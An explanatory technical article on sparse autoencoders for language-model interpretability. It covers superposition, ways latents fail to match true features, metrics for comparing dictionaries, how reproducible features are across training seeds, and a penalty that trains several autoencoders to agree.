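# Training sparse autoencoders to agree, as a way to find features that are in the data

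## What is a sparse autoencoder, and when is one of its features spurious?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts called features. Some features correspond to something in the data that the larger network processes, but others don't. To address this, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* to train several SAEs on the same data and penalise them when their features differ. They reasoned that a feature is more likely to be real if several SAEs learn it. This meaning of "real" comes from a hypothesis about how neural networks store information.

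### Why single neurons are hard to read

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). One can treat this list as a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. Interpreting a layer by looking at which texts make each neuron active often fails, because one neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

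The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions and gives each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in very small networks with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

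Storing features along directions that aren't perpendicular causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can tolerate this if features rarely occur together. Interference is also smaller in a large space, because although *n* dimensions hold only *n* perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. When there are more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

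On this picture an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j} a_j \mathbf{f}_j ,$$

in which most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given input. The directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the input features. In synthetic data the experimenter chooses them. In a language model nobody knows them, and it is not even settled what would count as one. Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions and worked, loosely, with "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron". Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are composed of features at all or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

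### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to run that sum backwards, recovering both the directions and the strengths from the vectors $\mathbf{x}$ alone. It has one hidden layer, usually wider than $\mathbf{x}$, and each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and adds a bias $\mathbf{b}$. The TopK function then keeps the $k$ largest results and sets all the others to zero:

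$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The decoder turns the surviving values back into a vector of the original size,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}'\mathbf{z} = \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$, the *i*-th column of $\mathbf{W}'$, is the decoder direction of latent *i*, i.e. the vector that this latent adds to the output when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$. Note that the input features appear nowhere in this loss. The hope is that a network which has to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from only $k$ directions will do best by finding the directions that generated it.

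*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced this design for images, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, up to an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Other SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, use a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) instead of a fixed $k$. This penalty needs tuning, and it also shrinks every activation towards zero.

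Marks and colleagues, like Makhzani and Frey, tie the weights, so that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, $\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W}^\top$. This halves the number of weights and gives each latent a single direction, which is used both to compute its activation and to reconstruct the input.

For example, suppose an autoencoder has two input dimensions, no bias, and three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the input (3, 4), the encoder gives activations of 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the largest, so the output is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the input exactly.

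An inactive latent, one that is never among the $k$ largest, adds nothing to any output, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and its direction stops changing, possibly close to its random starting point. Makhzani and Frey found that when $k$ is small, training selects a few units in the first rounds and reinforces them in later ones, while the rest never get adjusted. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it.

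### How a latent can miss the input features

A latent is spurious if its decoder direction matches no input feature. That can happen in several ways, which have different causes.

Marks and colleagues mention splitting, where one input feature spreads over several latents. The best-known case comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model. With 512 latents, one was specific to text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). With 4,096 there were three, one of which fired more on letters and another more on digits, and with 16,384 there were many more. Splitting is not obviously a fault. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", and point out that a person can still easily identify both.

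Composition is the reverse, where one latent carries a mixture of several input features. Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose that $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ are common and often occur together, that $\mathbf{f}_3$ is rare, and that the SAE has three latents. When $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ occur together, a dictionary (the set of decoder directions) with one latent per feature needs two active latents, while a dictionary with $\mathbf{f}_1$, $\mathbf{f}_2$ and their sum needs only one. If $\mathbf{f}_3$ is rare enough, the gain in sparsity outweighs the error on inputs that contain it, and the SAE learns the sum instead of $\mathbf{f}_3$. Adding latents may not help, because the extra ones can represent mixtures of $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ in other proportions.

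This also makes feature splitting harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that many fine-grained true features lie in tight clusters, which a narrow SAE represents with fewer, coarser features. But mixtures that share a component, such as "the" combined with each of a hundred contexts, would also point in similar directions and look like such a cluster.

In language models, the evidence for composition is indirect. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work of this kind, in which an "Einstein" latent decomposed into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Judging whether a latent is a mixture requires knowing the true features, which can be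 misidentified even in toy data. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) reported composed latents in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, but after a reader worked through the mathematics, one of them conceded that the true features of their first dataset were not the ones they had claimed.

Absorption, a term from Chanin and colleagues, occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. An SAE that represents both facts separately has to activate two latents on "short". It needs only one if the "short" latent's direction includes the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent stays off for that token. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur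 only together with feature 0, the direction of the latent for feature 1 became $\mathbf{f}_0 + \mathbf{f}_1$, and the latent for feature 0 stayed off whenever feature 1 was present. Reconstruction was perfect in both cases.

The silent latent still has exactly the right direction, so any test that checks only directions would pass it. The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, where a "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" and a latent for the word "short" supplies the missing component. The pattern was present in every language-model SAE tested, including TopK SAEs.

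Finally, a direction may have nothing to do with any input feature, alone or in combination. The simplest example is an inactive latent whose weights have stayed near their random starting values. Marks and colleagues mention such directions as a possible failure, alongside splitting and composition, and worry that studying an SAE with these faults may not reveal anything about the underlying network.

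### Why a low reconstruction loss does not settle it

The reconstruction loss does not always reveal wrong directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the input features be $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0, 1)$, and let the data contain equal numbers of two inputs, $(1, 0)$, which has only $\mathbf{f}_1$, and $(1, 1)$, which has both features. Take an SAE with two latents, tied weights, no bias and $k = 1$.

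With the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder reconstructs (1, 0) exactly. On (1, 1) both latents reach 1, but TopK can keep only one of them, so the squared error is 1. Now suppose we replace the second direction with the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71). On (1, 0) the latents reach 1 and 0.71, so TopK keeps the first and the output is exact. On (1, 1) they reach 1 and 1.41, so TopK keeps the diagonal and the output is 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), which is also exact. Training on this loss would therefore favour the incorrect pair, which has zero loss, over the correct one.

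Setting $k = 2$, to allow for inputs that contain two features, lets the correct pair of directions reconstruct every input. Every other pair of perpendicular unit vectors does so too, because $\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{W}$ is then the identity matrix and the output equals the input whatever the data. Turning both directions by 45° leaves the loss at zero, even though neither direction then matches a feature. Marks and colleagues give this identity function as their example of a solution that optimises the loss but gives no information about the features. Gao and colleagues describe a degenerate solution at the other extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ and a latent for every possible direction, which also reconstructs perfectly but has no structure.

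SAEs in practice lie between those extremes, with many more latents than dimensions and a small $k$, so the question has to be tested empirically. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which Marks and colleagues use, recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models, TopK recovered 43%. The other three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly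 all of them among the most frequent.

An explained variance of 67% or 71% is some way from a perfect reconstruction, so those results don't show whether an SAE with a very low loss could be as wrong. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 features. The reconstruction error was close to its floor, yet in every setting the SAEs matched fewer than 4% of the features on average. These SAEs had roughly ten times too much activity in the hidden layer, so the result applies more to SAEs that are not sparse enough than to a TopK SAE with a well-chosen $k$.

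### How to measure whether directions match

"Match" needs a number, and nearly all of this literature uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. The cut-off for a match is conventional. Korznikov and colleagues look at 0.8, while *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* uses 0.95. The diagonal in the example above has a similarity of 0.71 with each feature, which is below both cut-offs.

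To compare whole dictionaries one has to decide which direction to hold against which. Nearest-neighbour matching takes each direction in one dictionary and finds the most similar direction in the other, regardless of whether that partner is already in use. Averaging the resulting cosines gives the mean maximum cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{\mathbf{a} \in A} \max_{\mathbf{b} \in B} \cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}),$$

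where $|A|$ is the number of directions in $A$. One-to-one matching lets each direction serve only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity under that rule.

Suppose that there are three input features along the axes of three-dimensional space, $F = \{\mathbf{f}_1, \mathbf{f}_2, \mathbf{f}_3\}$, and an SAE whose three decoder directions $A$ all lean towards the first axis. The cosines are:

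| | f₁ = (1, 0, 0) | f₂ = (0, 1, 0) | f₃ = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₃ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

MMCS(*A*, *F*) averages the largest entry in each row, giving (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.87. All three maxima are in the f₁ column, so all three latents are matched to f₁. MMCS(*F*, *A*) averages the largest entry in each column, giving (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.73. The order of the arguments matters because a low MMCS(*A*, *F*) suggests that some latents are spurious, while a low MMCS(*F*, *A*) suggests that the SAE missed some features. Korznikov and colleagues measure recovery with MMCS(*F*, *A*).

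The gap can be much wider. If all three latents were copies of f₁, MMCS(*A*, *F*) would be 1 even though two of the three features had no latent, and MMCS(*F*, *A*) would be 1/3. One-to-one matching gives 0.73 for the table and 1/3 for the copies, so duplicate latents don't inflate its score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs on synthetic data, uses one-to-one matching for its main recovery score and separately measures how many latents track a feature that no other latent tracks. Marks and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to compare two finished SAEs, but they use plain MMCS in their agreement penalty, the term that pushes SAEs together during training.

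The low end of the scale is also above zero, because an arbitrary vector has, by chance, a cosine of roughly 0.19 with the nearest of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Marks and colleagues used these sizes in their synthetic test.

All of this requires knowing $F$. For a language model we don't know $F$, so we can only compare an SAE's dictionary with those of other SAEs, such as one trained on the same activations with a different seed (the number that fixes the random initial weights).

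## Do independently trained sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations, with the same architecture and loss but different seeds, differ only in their initial weights. Both can learn a direction that reflects structure in the data, but a direction caused by one run's initial weights should not appear in the other run. Marks and colleagues therefore treat a feature's recurrence across runs as a sign that it is in the data.

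### What the argument assumes

Let *r* be the probability that a real latent, meaning one that matches an input feature, has a counterpart in a second run, and let *s* be the same probability for a spurious latent. Finding a counterpart multiplies the odds that the latent is real by *r*/*s*. Suppose the odds start even and *r* = 0.8. If *s* = 0.1, a counterpart raises the probability that the latent is real from 50% to 89%. If *s* = 0.6, the probability rises only to 57%. So a counterpart is strong evidence that a latent is real only if real latents recur much more often than spurious ones.

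Latents from different runs are unlikely to match by chance. In 768 dimensions, an arbitrary vector has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the nearest of 32,768 random directions, so if two latents reach 0.7, a common cut-off for a match, the similarity must come from something the runs share. The runs share the loss and the sparsity constraint as well as the data, and these can lead every run to the same error. In the two-dimensional example above with *k* = 1, every run that reaches zero loss learns the incorrect diagonal. The argument therefore assumes that most errors come from the initial weights and not from the training objective.

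A control experiment supports part of this assumption. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from many seeds on the activations of GPT-2, then did the same with a GPT-2 that had random weights. Many latents recurred across seeds on the trained model, but a much smaller share did on the random one, so the SAE training procedure can't produce that much agreement by itself. The runs could still be agreeing on mixtures of real features, because a trained model would supply those too.

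The argument also assumes that runs usually find the real features (otherwise *r* is low) and that the runs are independent. Independence is easy to lose unintentionally. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs, so latents that match across the collection may be similar partly because of a common starting point. An agreement penalty also removes independence, because it trains the SAEs to match, so their agreement is no longer the same kind of evidence.

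### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much SAEs agree when they are not trained to agree. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens of text. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order, so only the random seed differed.

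The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents between SAEs. A latent's encoder and decoder directions start out the same in their SAEs but can diverge during training because the weights aren't tied. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In the preprint, they called the remaining latents orphans.

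By this rule, 42% of latents were shared. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same figure, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, only 30% were shared. The model, the training text and the number of latents all differ between the two cases, so it's unclear which of them lowered the overlap. The published version keeps the preprint's 42% and 30% figures.

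Some orphans are related to latents in the other SAE. When the encoder and decoder matchings gave a latent different partners, the average cosine similarity was 0.33, about twice what random directions would give.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, that share would be only 0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3%, so some latents must recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, although extrapolating from nine runs is risky.

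Gerasimov and colleagues saw this split more directly with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The 75% isn't comparable with the 42% on Pythia-160M, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and narrower SAEs, required only a decoder cosine of 0.7 for a match, and didn't check the encoder.

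The figures vary widely even under the stricter rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied it to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and found that fewer than 2% of latents were shared. TopK SAEs, the kind that Marks and colleagues use, can therefore disagree a lot, which leaves room for a penalty to bring them closer together.

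### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia-160M fell with more latents and with higher *k*, and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU activations and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at a similar level of sparsity. These results fit earlier work that found over 90% of latents shared between GPT-2 SAEs, since those SAEs used ReLU and had fewer latents.

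Gerasimov and colleagues measured two of these effects. In the following table, a stable latent is one that reappears in at least 95% of other runs, and an unstable latent is one that reappears in at most 5%.

| SAE on GPT-2 | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
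| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

In this table, the SAEs that reconstruct better are also less reproducible. With more active latents per token, the same vector can be divided among them in more ways, and the loss differs less between those ways.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima, since training from different starting points can end in different ones. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because it is discontinuous. A small change in the weights can push a latent out of the *k* largest, which abruptly removes its contribution. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it becomes more common with smaller *k* and longer training, both of which increase the overlap between runs.

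### Many orphans have clear interpretations

If orphans were just noise, it should be hard to say what they respond to. To test this, Paulo and Belrose gave a language model 40 examples of text that activated a latent and asked for a short explanation. The model then had to use the explanation to tell 100 sequences that activated the latent from 100 that didn't. The explanations scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

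Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also had high scores. For example, one latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its match in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to word fragments. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples for a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other, so the examples show that such orphans exist, but not how common they are.

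They conclude that a single run misses many interpretable features. That is a reasonable reading, but a good explanation doesn't prove that a latent is real. In the control with a random GPT-2, explanations could still score highly although the latents did not recur. On the trained GPT-2, explanations for unstable latents mentioned substrings more often than those for stable latents (38.9% against 11.3%) and phrases less often (4.1% against 32.0%). Word fragments are less interesting than phrases, but they are still in the text. Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in which some true features fail to recur.

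### How high can agreement go?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that high agreement is achievable with the right choice of architecture and settings. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries *A* and *B* with *n* decoder directions each, it is

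$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\sigma(i)})\right| ,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions count as a match.

TopK SAEs reached 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and *k* = 80. These figures can't be compared directly with the 42% and 30% because they are average similarities, not shares of latents that passed a cut-off. An average of 0.82 could mean that 82% of latents have an exact partner and the rest have none, or that every latent has a partner at 0.82. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, 83% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a cut-off of 0.7. Checking the encoder directions too, as Paulo and Belrose did, could lower that share further.

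Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each architecture and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the winning *k* of 20 was the smallest of the six values they tried. Their SAEs there had half as many latents as those of Paulo and Belrose, which should also increase the overlap. I think of 0.82 as

 what favourable settings can achieve, and not as a typical value.

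Theory gives a reason to expect agreement under ideal conditions. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity *k* if no two different combinations of at most *k* latents produce the same output. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that if two such dictionaries both reconstruct a sufficiently rich dataset exactly with *k* latents per input, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. They also prove that an SAE satisfies the spark condition if its encoder recovers every combination of at most *k* latents from the decoder's output.

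The theorem explains why sparsity can pin down a dictionary that has more directions than dimensions, but its conditions are far from practice. It needs near-perfect reconstruction, and the dataset that guarantees uniqueness contains

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

combinations for a dictionary of *n* latents. With 16 latents and *k* = 3 this is 940,800, already more than the 50,000 data points in the smallest synthetic test that Song and colleagues ran. With 16,384 latents and *k* = 20 it is about 10¹³³. They accept that high agreement on language models is empirical evidence of consistency and not a formal guarantee.

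In synthetic data, agreement depended on whether the SAE had the right number of latents. With 16 input features, 16 latents and the correct *k*, TopK SAEs agreed almost perfectly, and agreement and recovery of the true features rose together during training. With 80 features and 160 latents, agreement (PW-MCC) was only 0.77, although the SAEs recovered the features well, with an average cosine of 0.95. Agreement was lower partly because different runs had learned different near-duplicates of the same features, and partly because recovery counts only the 80 latents matched to a feature, while PW-MCC counts all 160. With 800 features and 80 latents, agreement fell to 0.60 because the SAEs had too few latents to represent most of the features.

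Latents that are active more often also tend to match more closely. On Pythia-160M, pairs active between about 2 and 54 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.74, compared with 0.89 for those active between about 1,200 and 26,700 times. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents tended to be orphans, though some orphans were active more often than latents that recurred in every run. Recurrence therefore partly measures how common a feature is, so failure to recur is weaker evidence against a rare feature than against a common one.

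Studies disagree about how reproducible ReLU SAEs are. Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.47 for them on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B, well below TopK. Two other studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found them more reproducible than TopK. Inactive latents may explain some of the disagreement, because PW-MCC averages over every latent. Many latents in the ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues were rarely or never active, while Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive such latents. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the same SAEs with and without their inactive latents.

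### Does more data help?

Longer training increases overlap, so orphans may just be latents that haven't finished training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. They compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same rule for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose.

For reconstruction, they measured the share of the language model's performance that survives when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the next token as well as before, and 0 means that it does no better than with the activations set to zero. The results for Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, were:

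| Training tokens | Reconstruction score relative to the reference | Same partner in both matchings | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.007 | 67% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | −0.002 | 80% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | −0.002 | 83% | 28.9% |

A good reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether an SAE's individual latents have settled. After 1% of the data, reconstruction was almost as good as the reference, but hardly any latents were shared. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, the reconstruction score barely changed, while the proportion of shared latents rose by 12 percentage points. For ReLU SAEs on the same model, the proportion rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. It also rose with more training data for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

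These percentages don't measure agreement between seeds. Each comes from comparing a smaller run with a larger one, and the two may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with different starting weights. If the weights were the same, some of the similarity comes from that, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

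Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a smaller and a larger run will converge on the same features if both have the same objective, the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the full distribution, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. More data brings the sample closer to the full distribution, but it can't make the best solution unique or guarantee that training escapes a local optimum. The results of the longest training runs are consistent with this. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%.

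## How are sparse autoencoders trained to agree?

More data doesn't bring SAEs into full agreement, but a term in the loss can push them towards it. Marks and colleagues call their version of this mutual feature regularisation (MFR). It combines an agreement penalty with a rule for restarting SAEs that begin badly, and it works as follows:

1. Create *N* SAEs with different random weights and start training them on the same data.
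2. Early in training, often within the first 100 steps, measure how many latents of each SAE stay inactive.
3. If an SAE is over a threshold, restart it from new random weights.
4. Train every SAE to reduce its own reconstruction loss plus a penalty that all *N* share, which grows as their directions become less similar.

Marks and colleagues trained two SAEs on synthetic data, both with *k* = 36. They trained five on activations from GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, with *k* set to 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. They also trained five on recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), with *k* from 12 to 60. The SAEs in the GPT-2 and EEG experiments differ in sparsity as well as in their initial weights, so the penalty also discourages differences caused by *k*.

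### The agreement penalty

The penalty uses MMCS, the average cosine between each direction in one dictionary and its nearest counterpart in another:

$$P = \frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{N} \left(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}(\mathbf{W}^{(i)}, \mathbf{W}^{(j)})\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of the *i*-th SAE, with one row per latent, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all $\binom{N}{2} = N(N-1)/2$ pairs of SAEs. For example, if three SAEs have pairwise MMCS of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average shortfall from 1 is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 3$ the penalty is 0.6. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes the full training objective as the usual SAE loss plus this term.

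Dividing by the number of pairs keeps the penalty on the same scale for any *N*, but weakens its effect on each SAE as *N* grows. Each SAE belongs to *N* − 1 of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the terms that involve it have a total weight of $2\alpha/N$, which is $\alpha$ with two SAEs and $0.4\alpha$ with five.

The order within a pair also matters, because MMCS is not symmetric and the formula counts each pair in only one order. Every direction in the earlier SAE has a nearest counterpart in the later one, so the penalty acts on all the earlier SAE's directions. A direction in the later SAE gets no gradient from that pair if it is not the nearest counterpart of any direction in the earlier one. The last SAE is never the earlier one in a pair, so the penalty may not affect some of its latents at all. Adding the MMCS in the opposite order would fix this with little extra computation, since it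 uses the same cosines.

### How the penalty moves two directions

Take a direction $\mathbf{u}$ in one SAE and its nearest counterpart $\mathbf{v}$ in another, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Write $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ for the same directions scaled to length 1, and *c* for their cosine. Differentiating

$$c = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

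with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ gives

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial \mathbf{u}} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|} - \frac{(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}) \, \mathbf{u}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^3 \, \|\mathbf{v}\|} = \frac{1}{\|\mathbf{u}\|} \left(\hat{\mathbf{v}} - c \, \hat{\mathbf{u}}\right).$$

The penalty contains $-c$, multiplied by $\alpha$ and divided by the number of pairs and the number of latents. Gradient descent therefore moves $\mathbf{u}$ along $\hat{\mathbf{v}} - c\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, which is $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ minus its component along $\mathbf{u}$. This vector is perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, so a small step turns $\mathbf{u}$ towards $\mathbf{v}$ and barely changes its length. The gradient of $c$ with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ has size $\sin\theta / \|\mathbf{u}\|$. Swapping $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ gives the gradient for $\mathbf{v}$.

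For example, let $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.6, which is an angle of 53°. The formula gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} - c\,\hat{\mathbf{u}} = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.8),$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} - c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

A step of 0.25 along each of these moves $\mathbf{u}$ to (1, 0.2) and $\mathbf{v}$ to (0.76, 0.68). The cosine is now 0.86 and the angle about 31°. Each vector has turned by 11°, and with further steps they would meet halfway between their starting points. (Marks and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so their actual steps differ from these.)

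The penalty pulls the two directions towards each other equally, so it doesn't favor a correct direction over an incorrect one. If $\mathbf{u}$ already matched an input feature and $\mathbf{v}$ did not, the penalty would pull $\mathbf{u}$ away from the feature as strongly as it pulled $\mathbf{v}$ towards it, and only the reconstruction loss could hold $\mathbf{u}$ in place.

MMCS recomputes the maximum each time, so a latent's nearest counterpart can change from one step to the next. The gradient comes only from the current nearest counterpart, even if another direction is almost as close.

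### The penalty compares weights, not activations

The penalty depends only on the current weights, not on the input batch. Two SAEs with identical directions have zero penalty even if their encoder biases or their *k* differ, although they may then activate different latents on the same text. SAEs with *k* = 6 and *k* = 30 can therefore be trained in the same run, since in principle they could learn the same dictionary and use different numbers of directions from it at a time.

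Every latent of the earlier SAE in a pair counts equally in the average, whether it is active on a tenth of the inputs or on none. The penalty therefore turns an inactive latent, which the reconstruction loss can't move, towards its nearest counterpart in another SAE. If that counterpart is active, the inactive latent's activation may start to rank among the *k* largest. If both are inactive, they turn towards each other, and agreement rises without either SAE learning anything about the data.

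Tied weights simplify the comparison. If an SAE had separate encoder and decoder weights, one would have to choose which to penalise. The choice would matter because matching features across SAEs by their encoder weights often gives different pairs from matching them by their decoder weights, as Paulo and Belrose found.

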